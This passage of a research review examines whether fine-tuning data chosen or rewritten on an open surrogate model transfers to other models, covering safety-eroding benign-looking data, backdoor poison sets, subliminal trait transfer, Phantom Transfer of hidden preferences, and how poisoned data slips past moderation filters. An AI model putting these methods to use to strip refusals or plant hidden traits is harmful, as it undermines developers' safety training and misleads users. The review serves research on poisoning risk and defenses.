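Li and colleagues measure transfer as the rise in score over the untouched model, which overstates it because fine-tuning on clean data alone produces much of that rise. On Llama-2-7B, the mixed data raises the score by 1.42 points, and clean Dolly data alone raises it by 1.12. Clean data accounts for 1.46 of 2.69 points on Llama-3 and 0.51 of 1.16 on Qwen2.

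The rewritten examples account for the remaining 0.30 points on Llama-2-7B, 1.23 on Llama-3 and 0.65 on Qwen2. The effect was therefore larger on the two targets than on the surrogate, Llama-2-7B. The retained shares would be about 410% and 217%, mostly because the diluted data had so little effect on the surrogate. The numbers are more sensible with less dilution. After the strictest filter removed 90% of the mixture, the rewritten examples made up nearly half of the remainder. Their lead over equally filtered clean data was then 1.65 points on Llama-2-7B, 2.32 on Llama-3 and 1.16 on Qwen2.

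This data clearly works across model families, but that doesn't show that optimizing it on a surrogate helps an attacker. The seeds were already openly harmful, with 100 standard harmful examples and 400 from a public collection of safety data, and harmful examples work on almost any model. Rewriting may have disguised them without making them more effective.

Li and colleagues applied the same procedure to benign and harmful seeds, optimizing separately for each target. The benign seeds gave scores of 2.88 on Llama-2, 2.71 on Llama-3 and 1.96 on Qwen2, while the harmful seeds gave 3.58, 4.32 and 3.68. Since the procedure was the same, the gap of 0.7 to 1.7 points comes from the starting text. When mixed with ordinary Dolly data, the benign-seeded examples scored 2.23, 3.05 and 2.27, hardly different from clean data on Llama-2 and Qwen2.

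The rewritten harmful examples were also weaker than openly harmful ones, which scored around 4.5 on all three models. But Llama Guard, a moderation model, flagged only 7 of the 100 rewritten examples, compared with 87 of 100 openly harmful ones.

The choice of surrogate made little difference either. Li and colleagues optimized data on each of their three main models and tested every set on all three. For a given target and setting, switching the surrogate changed the score by between 0.11 and 0.74 points. Llama-3 scored 4.32 with data optimized on Llama-3 and 4.09 with data optimized on Llama-2. For Qwen2, the figures were 3.68 and 3.18. This could mean that the data transfers very well because the rewriting finds features that damage every model. It could equally mean that the surrogate's gradients hardly matter, since using the target's own gradients helps so little.

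Some evidence suggests that the gradients do matter. When the researchers left out the first stage of the rewriting, which pursues gradient similarity alone, the score on Llama-2 fell from 3.58 to 3.15. But they didn't test that version on other models, and their main transfer test used only harmful seeds. A simple experiment still missing is to rewrite the same harmful seeds so that they look innocent and pass the quality filter, without computing any gradients, and train the other models on the result. Until someone runs it, the seed content looks like the better explanation for most of the effect.

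### Backdoor sets on nine models

Muhamed and colleagues compared their selected sets with random ones throughout. They took ten poison sets that SAILS had chosen on LLaMA-3-8B and ten random sets, and trained nine other models on each, without any further selection. Five were Llama models and four came from other developers.

They measured the loss on the backdoor behavior when the trigger was present, so a lower loss means a stronger backdoor. For each target, they compared the best of the ten SAILS sets with the best of the ten random sets. The table shows how much lower the loss was with SAILS. A negative number means the best random set had the lower loss.

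| Target | Refusal | Command | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.16 | +0.02 | +0.03 |
| Llama-2-7B | −0.02 | −0.16 | −0.03 |
| Llama-2-13B | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.03 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.04 | −0.08 | +0.12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.03 | +0.76 | −0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.00 | −0.07 | +0.03 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.03 | −0.43 | +0.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.03 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.07 |

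SAILS won on six of nine targets for refusal, four for command and six for compliance. Muhamed and colleagues take this as a sign that the properties of effective sets partly generalize across architectures, but the evidence is weak. If the choice of sets made no difference, SAILS would still win 16 or more of the 27 comparisons by chance about 22% of the time.

Most of the wins are also small. In the refusal setting, eight of the nine differences in loss are 0.04 or less in either direction. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B, the model most closely related to the surrogate, where the loss fell from 0.42 to 0.26. On the surrogate, the same method beat the best of 1,500 random sets by 33 percentage points of ASR in that setting.

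The researchers don't report ASR for the nine targets, but the losses suggest it was often low. On LLaMA-3-8B, random refusal sets averaged a loss of 0.86 and an ASR of 4%. On five of the nine targets, even the best SAILS set had a loss above 1. If loss and ASR are related in roughly the same way on those five models, neither random nor SAILS sets would have installed a reliable backdoor.

Taking the best of ten sets for each target also overstates how well both SAILS and random selection work, since an attacker would have to train the target to learn which set is best. The average loss of a single set over all nine targets is a fairer measure for an outsider. By this measure, the best SAILS set in the command setting was 7.3% below the random mean, and the best random set was 6.4% below it.

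Being in the same family helped only in the command setting, where SAILS had an average advantage of 0.09 on Llama models and −0.03 on the others. This benefit seems to depend on Llama-3.2-3B, since the average over the other four Llama models in the table is slightly negative. SAILS had an advantage in all three settings on Qwen3-4B, which is from another developer, but in none on Llama-2-7B. Muhamed and colleagues also found that when different models ranked the same random sets, the rankings from Mistral and Qwen3 were more similar than those from Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1.

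They also tried the influence method TRAK, selecting a set on each of ten models and testing every set on every model. No model did best with its own set in any of the three settings. The researchers conclude that influence scores are specific to each model and don't produce transferable selections. But if the scores were accurate and specific, a model's own set should often be the best for it. With ten sets to choose from, chance alone would make the model's own set the best in about three of 30 cases. The actual count of zero is slightly below that, which suggests that in these settings the scores contained little information about any model, including the one used to compute them.

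### Larger models, and models trained from scratch

Calculating gradients on a large model takes a lot of compute, so an attacker would prefer to choose data on a small surrogate and use it against a larger target. The results for Llama-2-13B suggest this can work, but that model is less than twice the size of the surrogate.

The evidence is much more limited for Llama-2-70B, which is ten times the size of the 7B model. Guan and colleagues report that examples selected on the smaller model also broke the 70B model's safety, again in comparison with the original. Li and colleagues measured a harmfulness score of 3.77 on the 70B model with the rewritten examples alone. With Dolly data mixed in, the score was 2.08, lower than clean Dolly data produced on any of the three smaller models they tested. Without a clean Dolly run on the 70B model, we can't tell whether the rewritten examples had any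 effect in the mixture. Both groups also trained the larger models with LoRA and the smaller ones in full, so the scores don't isolate the effect of size.

A different kind of test comes from pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from raw text. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) wanted to let dataset owners detect whether a model had been trained on their data. They picked a secret prompt and response, then optimized other texts so that their gradients pointed in the same direction as the secret pair's. The pair never appeared in the training data. They then trained a new model, from different random starting weights, on a corpus containing these texts.

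The new model still learned the secrets. In one experiment with a 360-million-weight model, the optimized texts made up 0.003% of the training tokens. The test checked whether the secret response was among the model's most likely next tokens, and the results had a probability as low as 10⁻¹⁴ of occurring by chance. That is roughly the probability that all four secret responses, each one token long, would rank in the top 20 of about 49,000 possible tokens by chance.

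Text optimized on one set of weights can affect a model that shares none of them. Fine-tuning attacks between sibling models are less demanding in this respect, because siblings may share much of their training. But Bouaziz and colleagues assume that the data owner knows the target's architecture and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), and a closed service's customer may know neither. Their test is also lenient, because a token can be among the 20 most likely without the model ever writing it. An attacker who wants a model to stop refusing needs a much larger change.

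For benign-looking selected data, the best current estimate is that a somewhat larger model of the same generation keeps most of the surrogate's gain, a next-generation model keeps a third to a half, and another developer's model keeps about a quarter. This estimate comes from one surrogate, mostly one pool of data, and models from 2023 and 2024. Backdoor sets have not reliably outperformed random ones on new models. Rewritten harmful data transfers best, but the surrogate may also matter least for this kind of data.

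## Why do architecture and safety training change the effect?

Data selected with Llama-2-7B as the surrogate was less effective on target models that differed more from it. Differences in the models' gradients may explain this, but the gradients of two different models can't be compared directly.

### Rankings instead of gradients

A gradient has one entry per weight, and a weight has a role only within its own network. Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B have different numbers of weights, so the dot product of their gradients is undefined. Two separately trained models with the same shape have gradients of the same length, but the 500th weight in one has no particular relation to the 500th weight in the other.

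An influence score is a single number for how much one text affects another within one model. The open and closed models can both score the same texts, and transfer requires them to rank those texts similarly, at least near the top. The scale doesn't matter, since multiplying all of a model's scores by ten doesn't change their order.

Suppose an attacker wants to pick the two most damaging of five examples (the scores are invented):

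| Example | Score on surrogate | Score on target |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| E | −0.2 | −0.4 |

The surrogate's top two examples are A and B, while the target's are D and A. On the target, A and B add up to 0.6, compared with 0.4 for an average random pair and 1.1 for the best pair. The selection transfers, but it captures only 0.2 of a possible 0.7 gain over a random pair. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.30, and some of that comes from both columns ranking E last, which doesn't help the attacker.

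If the target's scores rise roughly in a straight line with the surrogate's, the slope of that line gives the share of the gain that survives:

retained share of the score gain ≈ ρ × σ_target ÷ σ_surrogate

Here ρ is the correlation between the two models' scores, and σ is the standard deviation of each model's scores over the pool. The share can be low because the models disagree about which examples are dangerous, or because all the examples affect the target about equally.

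This account is derived from the algebra of influence scores, so it leaves out what they leave out, such as interactions between examples. The closest direct test is by Muhamed and colleagues, who compared how 11 models ranked the same random poison sets. The Llama models' rankings agreed moderately in the refusal setting, but the other two settings showed no clear family pattern. With only ten sets, even unrelated rankings typically have a correlation about 0.33 above or below zero.

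### An earlier account from classifiers

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, studied the same problem in classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. They took gradients with respect to the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. The surrogate and target receive the same pixels, so their gradients can be compared entry by entry.

Suppose an attacker may move an input by a distance ε. The best move according to the surrogate is along its gradient ĝ. If the target's gradient is g, the target's loss rises by about

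ε ⟨ĝ, g⟩ ÷ ‖ĝ‖ = ε ‖g‖ cos(ĝ, g)

An attacker with full access to the target would get an effect of ε‖g‖. Using a surrogate multiplies that effect by the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients, so a cosine of 0.6 leaves 60% of it. The two factors resemble those in the ranking account, since ‖g‖ measures how strongly the target reacts and the cosine measures how well the models agree.

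The researchers extended this to poisoning by replacing the loss on one altered input with the loss after training on an altered example. In tests on handwritten digits and faces, better-aligned surrogates produced poisons closer to those made on the target itself. The best surrogates for poisoning were generally about as complex as the target, with similarly strong regularization (a penalty that discourages overfitting), while simpler surrogates worked better for attacks on inputs. Some poisons made on a surrogate did more damage than those made on the target, because the search on a smoother model avoided poor solutions. This is one way a retained share can exceed 100%.

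Demontis and colleagues used small models, though. They made their poisoned digit images on linear and kernel classifiers with 500 training examples, and the attacks aimed to raise the overall error rate. We can only guess whether matching the complexity of the surrogate and target models also matters for removing refusals from a language model.

### Tokenizer, size and pre-training

A different tokenizer changes what a score measures. Llama-2 splits numbers into single digits, while Llama-3 uses groups of up to three. The first ten tokens of an answer, on which He and colleagues computed their gradients, can therefore cover different amounts of a math solution in the two models. The chat template, which wraps each turn of a conversation in special markers, may matter too. Alignment training uses these markers, so the surrogate scores examples in a format that the target may not use. Llama-3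 changed both the tokenizer and the template, and less of the gain transferred to it than to Llama-2-13B. But it also had new pre-training data and new alignment training, so we can't tell from this comparison which change was responsible.

The evidence on size is better, although it comes from models without safety training. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of 40 to 760 million weights on ten data distributions and compared their losses on six tests. Across the ten distributions, the losses of a 57-million-weight model closely tracked those of the largest model, which used 175 times as much compute. The smallest models' losses also tracked the largest model's well on four tests, but less well on two question-answering tests. Small models could be informative even on tasks where they did no better than guessing.

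Picking individual examples is harder than comparing whole data sets. Khaddaj and colleagues used influence scores to predict how a large image classifier, the largest in their experiment, would respond to changes in its training data. Scores from a network 1,000 times smaller did almost as well as the large model's own, with a correlation of 0.19 compared with 0.21. Both correlations are low, so the scores predicted poorly at any size. When the researchers used proxies to select pre-training text for a 760-million-weight language model, the benefit began to shrink once the proxy used only a quarter of the target's compute. A difference in size alone seems to be a modest obstacle. However, these small and large models had the same type of architecture and drew on the same data, which is unlikely to be true of an open surrogate and a closed target.

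Differences in pre-training data could change the ranking because an example's gradient depends on what the model has already learned. A model trained on a lot of school math has little to learn from another math problem, so the gradient for that problem should be small. This mechanism is plausible, and some results fit it. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* reports on fine-tuning Llama-3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma-3 models on the same harmless data in nine languages. Compliance with unsafe prompts rose as much as fourfold in some settings, and the change varied by model and language but did not track the models' general ability. The models may have been pre-trained on these languages in different proportions, but they also differ in architecture and alignment, which could explain the variation too.

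### Training settings

The target's training method can change the ranking even if the model stays the same. In LoRA, the usual method on closed services, the correction to a grid of weights is a product BA, with A starting at random values and B at zero. Let G and G′ be the full gradients of that grid for two examples. At the start, a LoRA step on the first example lowers the loss on the second by about

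η ⟨GAᵀ, G′Aᵀ⟩ instead of η ⟨G, G′⟩

Averaged over many random choices of A, the two agree up to a constant factor. With any single A, examples with similar scores can still swap places, so a ranking based on full gradients may not quite match the one that matters on the service.

Muhamed and colleagues used LoRA for their main backdoor tests and full training for a shopping agent built on Qwen3-4B. SAILS worked in both cases. For the agent, SAILS's best pair of poisoned examples reached an attack success rate of 91%, compared with 84% for the best of 750 random pairs. The tests used different models and tasks, so they don't show whether a poisoned set chosen under one training method works under the other.

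Learning rate can reverse a ranking outright. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-weight model on a web data set and on a version with stricter removal of duplicates. The original was better at one learning rate, and the stricter version was better at a slightly higher one. The likely reason appears when the influence calculation includes one more term:

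drop in loss ≈ ηa − ½η²c

Here a is the dot product of the gradients, and c measures how sharply the loss curves along the step. If one data set has a = 3 and c = 20, and another has a = 2 and c = 5, then at a learning rate of 0.05 the first lowers the loss by 0.125 and the second by 0.094. At a learning rate of 0.2, the first lowers it by 0.2 and the second by 0.3. An influence score contains only a, so two models with the same score may still have different values of c.

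The same researchers found that training the small model at a very low learning rate made its rankings far more reliable. Across 23 data sets, its rankings had a correlation above 0.95 with those of a tuned model with a billion weights. This is encouraging for scores based on a alone, but they compared pre-training data and tuned the large model separately for each data set. An attacker on a closed service can at most adjust a multiplier on the provider's learning rate.

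Batch size affected those pre-training rankings less, but it can determine whether a backdoor works. When Muhamed and colleagues doubled the clean data, the attack success rate was 0% with full-batch training but up to 71% with mini-batches, depending on the random seed, which controls the order of the examples.

A possible explanation is that small batches concentrate the poison. With nine poisoned examples and 1,800 clean ones, the poison makes up 0.5% of the examples in each full-batch step, but 5% of a batch of 20 that contains one poisoned example. Batches of 20 also mean about 90 steps per epoch instead of one. Either the higher concentration or the extra steps could be responsible. The 71% is the best single run, not an average, which matters mainly to an outsider, because a customer who can set the seed can try several.

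Longer training also moves the model away from the weights where the attacker computed the scores. Muhamed and colleagues tested baseline scores based on one and five training steps, which led to average attack success rates of 15% and 31% in the full-size settings. Using five steps instead of one helped, but the best of ten random sets did slightly better, averaging 34%.

### Refusals in the first few tokens

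Safety training may be the most important difference between models, because it creates the refusals that the attacker wants to remove. One explanation for its fragility is that refusals depend mainly on the first few tokens of the answer. Suppose a model begins its reply to a harmful request with an apology 98% of the time. The odds of an apology are then 49 to 1, which is a log-odds of 3.9 (using the natural logarithm), and fine-tuning only has to lower the log-odds by 3.9 to make an apology as likely as not. If the answer begins with "1." instead, the most natural continuation is the first item of a list.

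He and colleagues conjecture that this is one reason lists are so damaging. They measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of benign data and those of harmful examples, which was 0.05 for lists, 0.01 for GSM8K math problems and about −0.04 for random selections. Rewriting random answers as lists also raised the ASR sharply, so there is good evidence that list formatting weakens refusals in Llama-2-7B, but less evidence that the first token is the reason.

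Math fits the explanation less well. The gradients of math examples were barely similar to harmful ones, yet 100 math questions picked by keyword did more damage than 100 lists. Which format the surrogate selects also depends on the anchor. It selected mostly lists with the illegal-activities anchor, but with the hate-speech anchor, 32 of the top 100 Alpaca picks were math or unit-conversion questions. If refusals in most chat models depend on the first few tokens, susceptibility to both formats could be a shared weakness that helps the data transfer. A target trained to refuse even after starting to comply should be harder to affect this way.

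Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, propose that similarity among the training examples causes the problem, rather than the list format itself. They grouped Alpaca into 20 clusters by hidden state, drew 100 examples from a cluster of list questions and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on them. Harmfulness, reported as a percentage rather than the 1-to-5 score used elsewhere, was 56.3%, compared with 40.7% for examples chosen by similarity to harmful data. Because the cluster consisted of lists, this result can't distinguish between the two explanations. The rewriting experiment can't either, because putting random answers into list form also makes them more alike.

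### Similarity to the alignment data

Hsiung and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning does more damage when its data resembles the data used for alignment. Since developers rarely publish their alignment data, the researchers trained their own chat models from the Llama-2-7B base model. They mixed 52,000 ordinary conversations with safety examples that were either very similar to the later fine-tuning data, very dissimilar or random. Then they fine-tuned each model and measured harmfulness, in percent:

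| Fine-tuning data | 5,000 safety examples: similar | Random | Dissimilar | 1,000 safety examples: similar | Random | Dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca lists | 74.3 | 72.7 | 71.7 | 78.3 | 77.0 | 76.7 |
| Openly harmful | 67.0 | 66.7 | 69.7 | 76.7 | 76.3 | 76.3 |
| Alpaca | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 | 48.3 | 56.3 | 45.3 |
| SAMSum (chat summaries) | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 | 55.0 | 48.7 | 47.7 |

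Models with similar safety data did worse than those with dissimilar data in seven of the eight comparisons, which supports the hypothesis. But the differences range from 0.3 to 7.3 points, and the eighth comparison went the other way. The rounding in Hsiung and colleagues' results suggests that each figure is based on about 300 answers. If so, a difference has a standard error of around 4 points, and most of these differences could individually be due to chance. The headline effect of 10.33 points matches a test on Alpaca in which safety examples were also added to the fine-tuning data. The amount of safety data mattered more. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, harmfulness was 55.3% with no safety data and 32.3% with all 7,774 examples.

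The researchers propose that alignment on a narrow range of data produces refusals that fine-tuning on similar data easily overwrites. If so, a surrogate and a target aligned on different data would be vulnerable to different fine-tuning data, and the customer of a closed service can't see the target's alignment data. The experiment doesn't test this implication for transfer, because it never uses data selected with one model to fine-tune another.

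### Targets that any data weakens

Alignment also affects how much selection can add. If random data already removes most refusals, even perfectly chosen data can remove few more. This may partly explain why selection gained much less on Gemma-7B than on Llama-2-7B in experiments by He and colleagues, but correcting for Gemma's higher baseline did not close the gap.

Most Alpaca examples may weaken Gemma by about the same amount, which would make σ_target small. Or the worst examples may differ between the two models, which would make ρ small. Selecting examples on Gemma itself would help distinguish these explanations.

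### How well open models stand in for closed ones

Only the provider can compute influence scores on a closed model, but some services reveal the probabilities of likely output tokens. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) uses these probabilities to compare eleven models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The researchers asked yes-or-no questions about a passage and recorded each model's log-odds of "yes" and how much the log-odds changed when they deleted one sentence from the prompt.

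Agreement here is the squared correlation between two models' results, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship. Between open and closed models, the median was 0.67 for the answers and 0.40 for the effects of deleting sentences. Over all pairs, the figures were 0.72 and 0.45, and deleting single words instead of sentences lowered the 0.45 to 0.17. Models often gave the same answer without relying on the same parts of the text. Part of the gap between the two measures arises because models that both answer correctly look similar. Among questions whose correct answer was yes, the medians were 0.50 for answers and 0.43 for deletion effects, and among those whose correct answer was no, they were 0.41 and 0.43.

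Model family imperfectly predicted how closely two models' answers matched. Llama-3.3-70B matched GPT-4o's answers slightly better than GPT-4.1 did (0.85 against 0.84). Open models had very similar attention patterns, which record how much a model draws on each part of its input, but these patterns predicted almost nothing about which deletions would change another model's answer.

An attacker could use such a comparison to screen surrogates if the service reveals token probabilities. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because their token probabilities aren't available. The study also measures how models respond to text in a prompt, not how training on that text changes them. A surrogate that responds to a prompt as the target does might not change in the same way when trained on that text, and an attacker could find out only by fine-tuning the target.

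## Can hidden traits in data pass between model families?

In the attacks described so far, someone picks or rewrites examples for their predicted effect, and much of that effect can disappear when another developer's model is trained on them. Training data can also carry a trait of the model that wrote it, even when readers see no sign of it. A trait carried in numbers usually passes only to models built on the same base model, but one carried in ordinary prose can also reach other developers' models, including closed ones.

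### The number experiment

Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They use a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) to give a teacher model a trait, such as a love of owls. The teacher then continues short lists of numbers, and a filter discards any answer that contains anything other than numbers. The researchers fine-tune a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining lists without the system prompt. Finally, they ask the student to name its favorite animal, wording the question 50 different ways.

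A control student trains on numbers that the model wrote without the system prompt. The control is needed because fine-tuning on any data is likely to shift answers to such open-ended questions, as *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* points out.

The students often acquire the teacher's preference. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. More worrying traits can pass the same way. IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* describes a test in which misaligned teachers wrote reasoning that looked correct. Students trained on a filtered version gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, but control students trained on an aligned teacher's reasoning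 did not.

The effect mostly disappeared when the student had a different base model. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) note in *Phantom Transfer* that Qwen students trained on GPT-4o's numbers scored close to zero. Cloud and colleagues found one exception among the OpenAI models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 passed preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint.

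Keeping a model's weights hidden therefore doesn't prevent subliminal learning on a closed service, because the closed model can generate the number lists itself. But lists generated by an open surrogate work poorly in their place.

### The theorem on shared initialization

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why the base model matters. It assumes that the teacher and student start from identical weights. The teacher takes one small gradient step on some objective, such as preferring owls, and the student then takes one small step toward matching the teacher's outputs on any inputs. The student's step cannot point away from the teacher's. If the steps are small enough and not exactly perpendicular, the student also gets better at the teacher's objective.

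The core of the argument is short if the student minimizes half the squared difference between the outputs. Let εd be the teacher's small change in weights, and let J be the matrix of rates at which the outputs change with the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about εJd. With learning rate η, the student moves by

Δ ≈ ηε JᵀJd

and the dot product with the teacher's direction is

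⟨Δ, d⟩ ≈ ηε ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The result is a squared length, so it can't be negative, whatever the training inputs are about. The argument fails if the two models start from different weights, because the difference between their outputs then reflects all their earlier differences as well as the teacher's new preference, and d describes movement in a different network.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) repeats an experiment in which a toy teacher network learns to recognize handwritten digits. The network has three spare outputs that play no part in that task. A student with the same starting weights as the teacher learns to match only those three outputs, on images of random noise, and also becomes able to recognize digits.

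The theorem's conditions are much simpler than those of the number experiment, where the teacher gets its trait from a prompt rather than a gradient step, and the student takes many steps on sampled, filtered text. The theorem also shows only that shared starting weights are sufficient for transfer, so it does not rule out transfer between models that start from different weights.

### Numbers and different base models

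Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, looked for transfer of hidden traits between models in Pythia and OLMo, two families of small open models. Some of these models share initial weights, training data order or a training corpus, and others do not, so the researchers could vary each factor. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, then trained students on numbers the teachers generated. They trained control students on numbers from the unmodified models.

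The table gives the percentage of students that assigned the animal a higher probability than any control did. The last column shows how far those students exceeded their matched controls, in percentage points.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
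| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

In every row, successes were far more common than chance would predict, so transfer does not require a shared initialization. But the effects between models are small, and the medians exclude failures. Between Pythia and OLMo, 86% of the students did not beat the highest control. The results also come from a sweep over many training settings, and the strongest cross-model results in Pythia often needed long training that made the student worse at modeling language.

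Transfer also depends on which model is the teacher. Swapping teacher and student sometimes changed the strength of transfer a lot, even between models of the same size and architecture. Some Pythia checkpoints were good teachers but poor students, so a surrogate that barely responds to training on its own numbers might still produce numbers that affect another model.

Feng and colleagues ran the comparison on larger chat models. They prompted Qwen2.5-7B to love cats and had it write one million number sequences, then trained a Qwen student and a Llama-3.1-8B student on the same sequences, with several LoRA settings. The Qwen student named the cat as its favorite animal in 57% to 80% of answers, depending on the setting. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. If "a few percent" means 3%, the effect on Llama was about a twentieth of the effect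 on Qwen.

Each setting had only one run, but runs on 200,000 of the sequences, with two seeds per student, showed the same gap. Llama's small gain is measured against the untrained model, so some of it could be the drift that any fine-tuning causes.

The training method makes a large difference even when the base model is the same. With 25,800 sequences, a fully fine-tuned Qwen student named the cat 3% of the time, while a student trained with the smallest possible LoRA correction did so 87% of the time. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly. Feng and colleagues thus showed that subliminal learning is not an artifact of LoRA, contrary to what Nief and colleagues had concluded. Closed services tend to use LoRA, so a test using full fine-tuning could make a data set look safer than it is.

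### Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues replaced the numbers with ordinary instructions and answers, and got much stronger transfer between families. Their teachers were Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, and GPT-4.1, a closed model. Each teacher answered the Alpaca prompts concisely, with a system prompt that told it to feel positive about one of four targets: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom.

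The researchers then removed answers that referred to the target. They first checked the answers against about 100 word patterns per target, then had GPT-5.1-mini rate each answer three times for any sign of favorable sentiment. The remaining answers looked like a data set for teaching a model to be brief. For the controls, the same teachers answered the same prompts without the instruction about the target.

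They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B as students on this data. The specific success rate is the percentage of 50 "name your favorite" questions that the student answers with the exact target. The neighborhood rate also counts three related answers, such as Christianity for Catholicism. Both rates rose substantially in nearly all combinations of teacher, student and target, but stayed near zero for students trained on the control data.

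The table gives the rates for the two closed student models trained on data that Gemma-3 generated. The researchers had removed a random tenth of each data set as a baseline for their tests of defenses.

| Target | GPT-4.1, specific | GPT-4.1, neighborhood | GPT-4.1 mini, specific | GPT-4.1 mini, neighborhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 88% | 66% | 82% |
| Reagan | 80% | 90% | 78% | 64% |
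| Stalin | 33% | 55% | 59% | 63% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 60% | 36% | 52% |

This is clear evidence of transfer from an open model to closed ones. The controls differ from the poisoned data only in the teacher's instruction, so neither the prompts nor the training for brevity can explain the gain. The individual figures are rough, though, because a rate based on 50 questions has a standard error of up to 7 points. For Reagan, GPT-4.1 mini has a lower neighborhood rate than specific rate, which would be impossible if both came from the same answers.

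The main exception was the Stalin data written by GPT-4.1, which had little effect. Draganov and colleagues suggest that a well-aligned model may refuse to play a Stalin admirer, whatever its system prompt tells it. The strength of the effect was also hard to predict. In three additional students trained on Gemma-3's data, the specific rates were:

| Student | Reagan | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
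| Gemma-4-12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 12% |

The corresponding controls all scored 0%. The model most closely related to the teacher, Gemma-4, had by far the weakest response to the Reagan data. A close relationship between teacher and student mattered a great deal when the data consisted of numbers, but it gave no consistent advantage here.

A student sometimes picks up a related preference instead of the teacher's own. *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, an earlier account of this kind of experiment, reports that pro-Stalin data can produce a model that loves Lenin. Zhao and Zhong (2026) found a similar side effect with number data in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*. They compared 30 possible preferences at a time, and in 678 of 900 tests some other preference rose more than the teacher's own. In one case, a teacher that preferred emerald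 raised the student's preference for green more than for emerald. Their teachers and students shared a base model, but the result suggests that testing for a single answer can miss part of the effect.

The attacker also needs a large share of the training data. In a test on Gemma-3, 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000, so the percentage of poisoned examples mattered more than their number. The main data sets were entirely poisoned, which usually only a customer can arrange.

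Draganov and colleagues also built a backdoor version in which mentions of Reagan made the student favor Catholicism. All four students, including the two closed ones, named Catholicism more often with Reagan-related triggers than with unrelated ones. Swapping the trigger and the target worked much less well.

These results all measure stated preferences, which developers have little reason to protect through alignment training. Attacks that use benign-looking data to weaken refusals, covered in an earlier section, transferred less reliably.

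### What the defense tests imply

Draganov and colleagues tested 11 ways of cleaning the data before training. Some looked for unusual words or outliers, and others used a language model to judge the examples. In the strongest versions, the model was given the target and an explanation of how the attack worked. None of the main filters flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same share as they flagged in clean data. The preference usually survived, and the researchers conclude that checks on individual examples cannot reliably stop such attacks.

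In the abstract, they go further and write that even someone who knows how the poison got into the data can't filter it out. But in their own tests, some defenses partly worked. When another model paraphrased every answer, the average specific rate over the four targets fell from 57% to 39% for GPT-4.1 and from 60% to 33% for GPT-4.1 mini. One classifier that they trained on examples of the actual poison reduced the rate for Stalin to zero, but the other three attacks still worked.

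Feng and colleagues also listed words that suggest Catholicism without naming it, such as "grace" and "reverence", and found that about one in 200 of the released examples contained at least one. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a better judge than the original, used the same judging instructions and rejected about half of a sample of these examples, but only 2% of the others. The researchers then had the same teacher write new data and used Gemini to filter it. Students trained on the new data with the smallest LoRA setting named Catholicism about half as often as before. This was a single run, but it suggests that the original filter had left some meaning related to Catholicism in the text.

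This is also why the effect isn't subliminal learning in the strict sense. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* explains that answers to open-ended prompts still contain associations with the target, hidden in text that looks reasonable for the prompt. A teacher model can't express associations comparably in lists of numbers. In *Phantom Transfer*, open-ended prompts produced much stronger poison than more restrictive ones, which fits this explanation.

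Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, found that more serious traits can also pass between model families in ordinary text. The chat model Qwen3.5-9B often denies documented facts about subjects the Chinese government censors. Conmy had it answer 20,000 general prompts, removed the four examples that a classifier flagged as sensitive, and trained a Llama base model on the rest. The resulting model denied about 35% of the documented facts, compared with 1% without this training. Conmy adds that the cause may be more general political content in the data.

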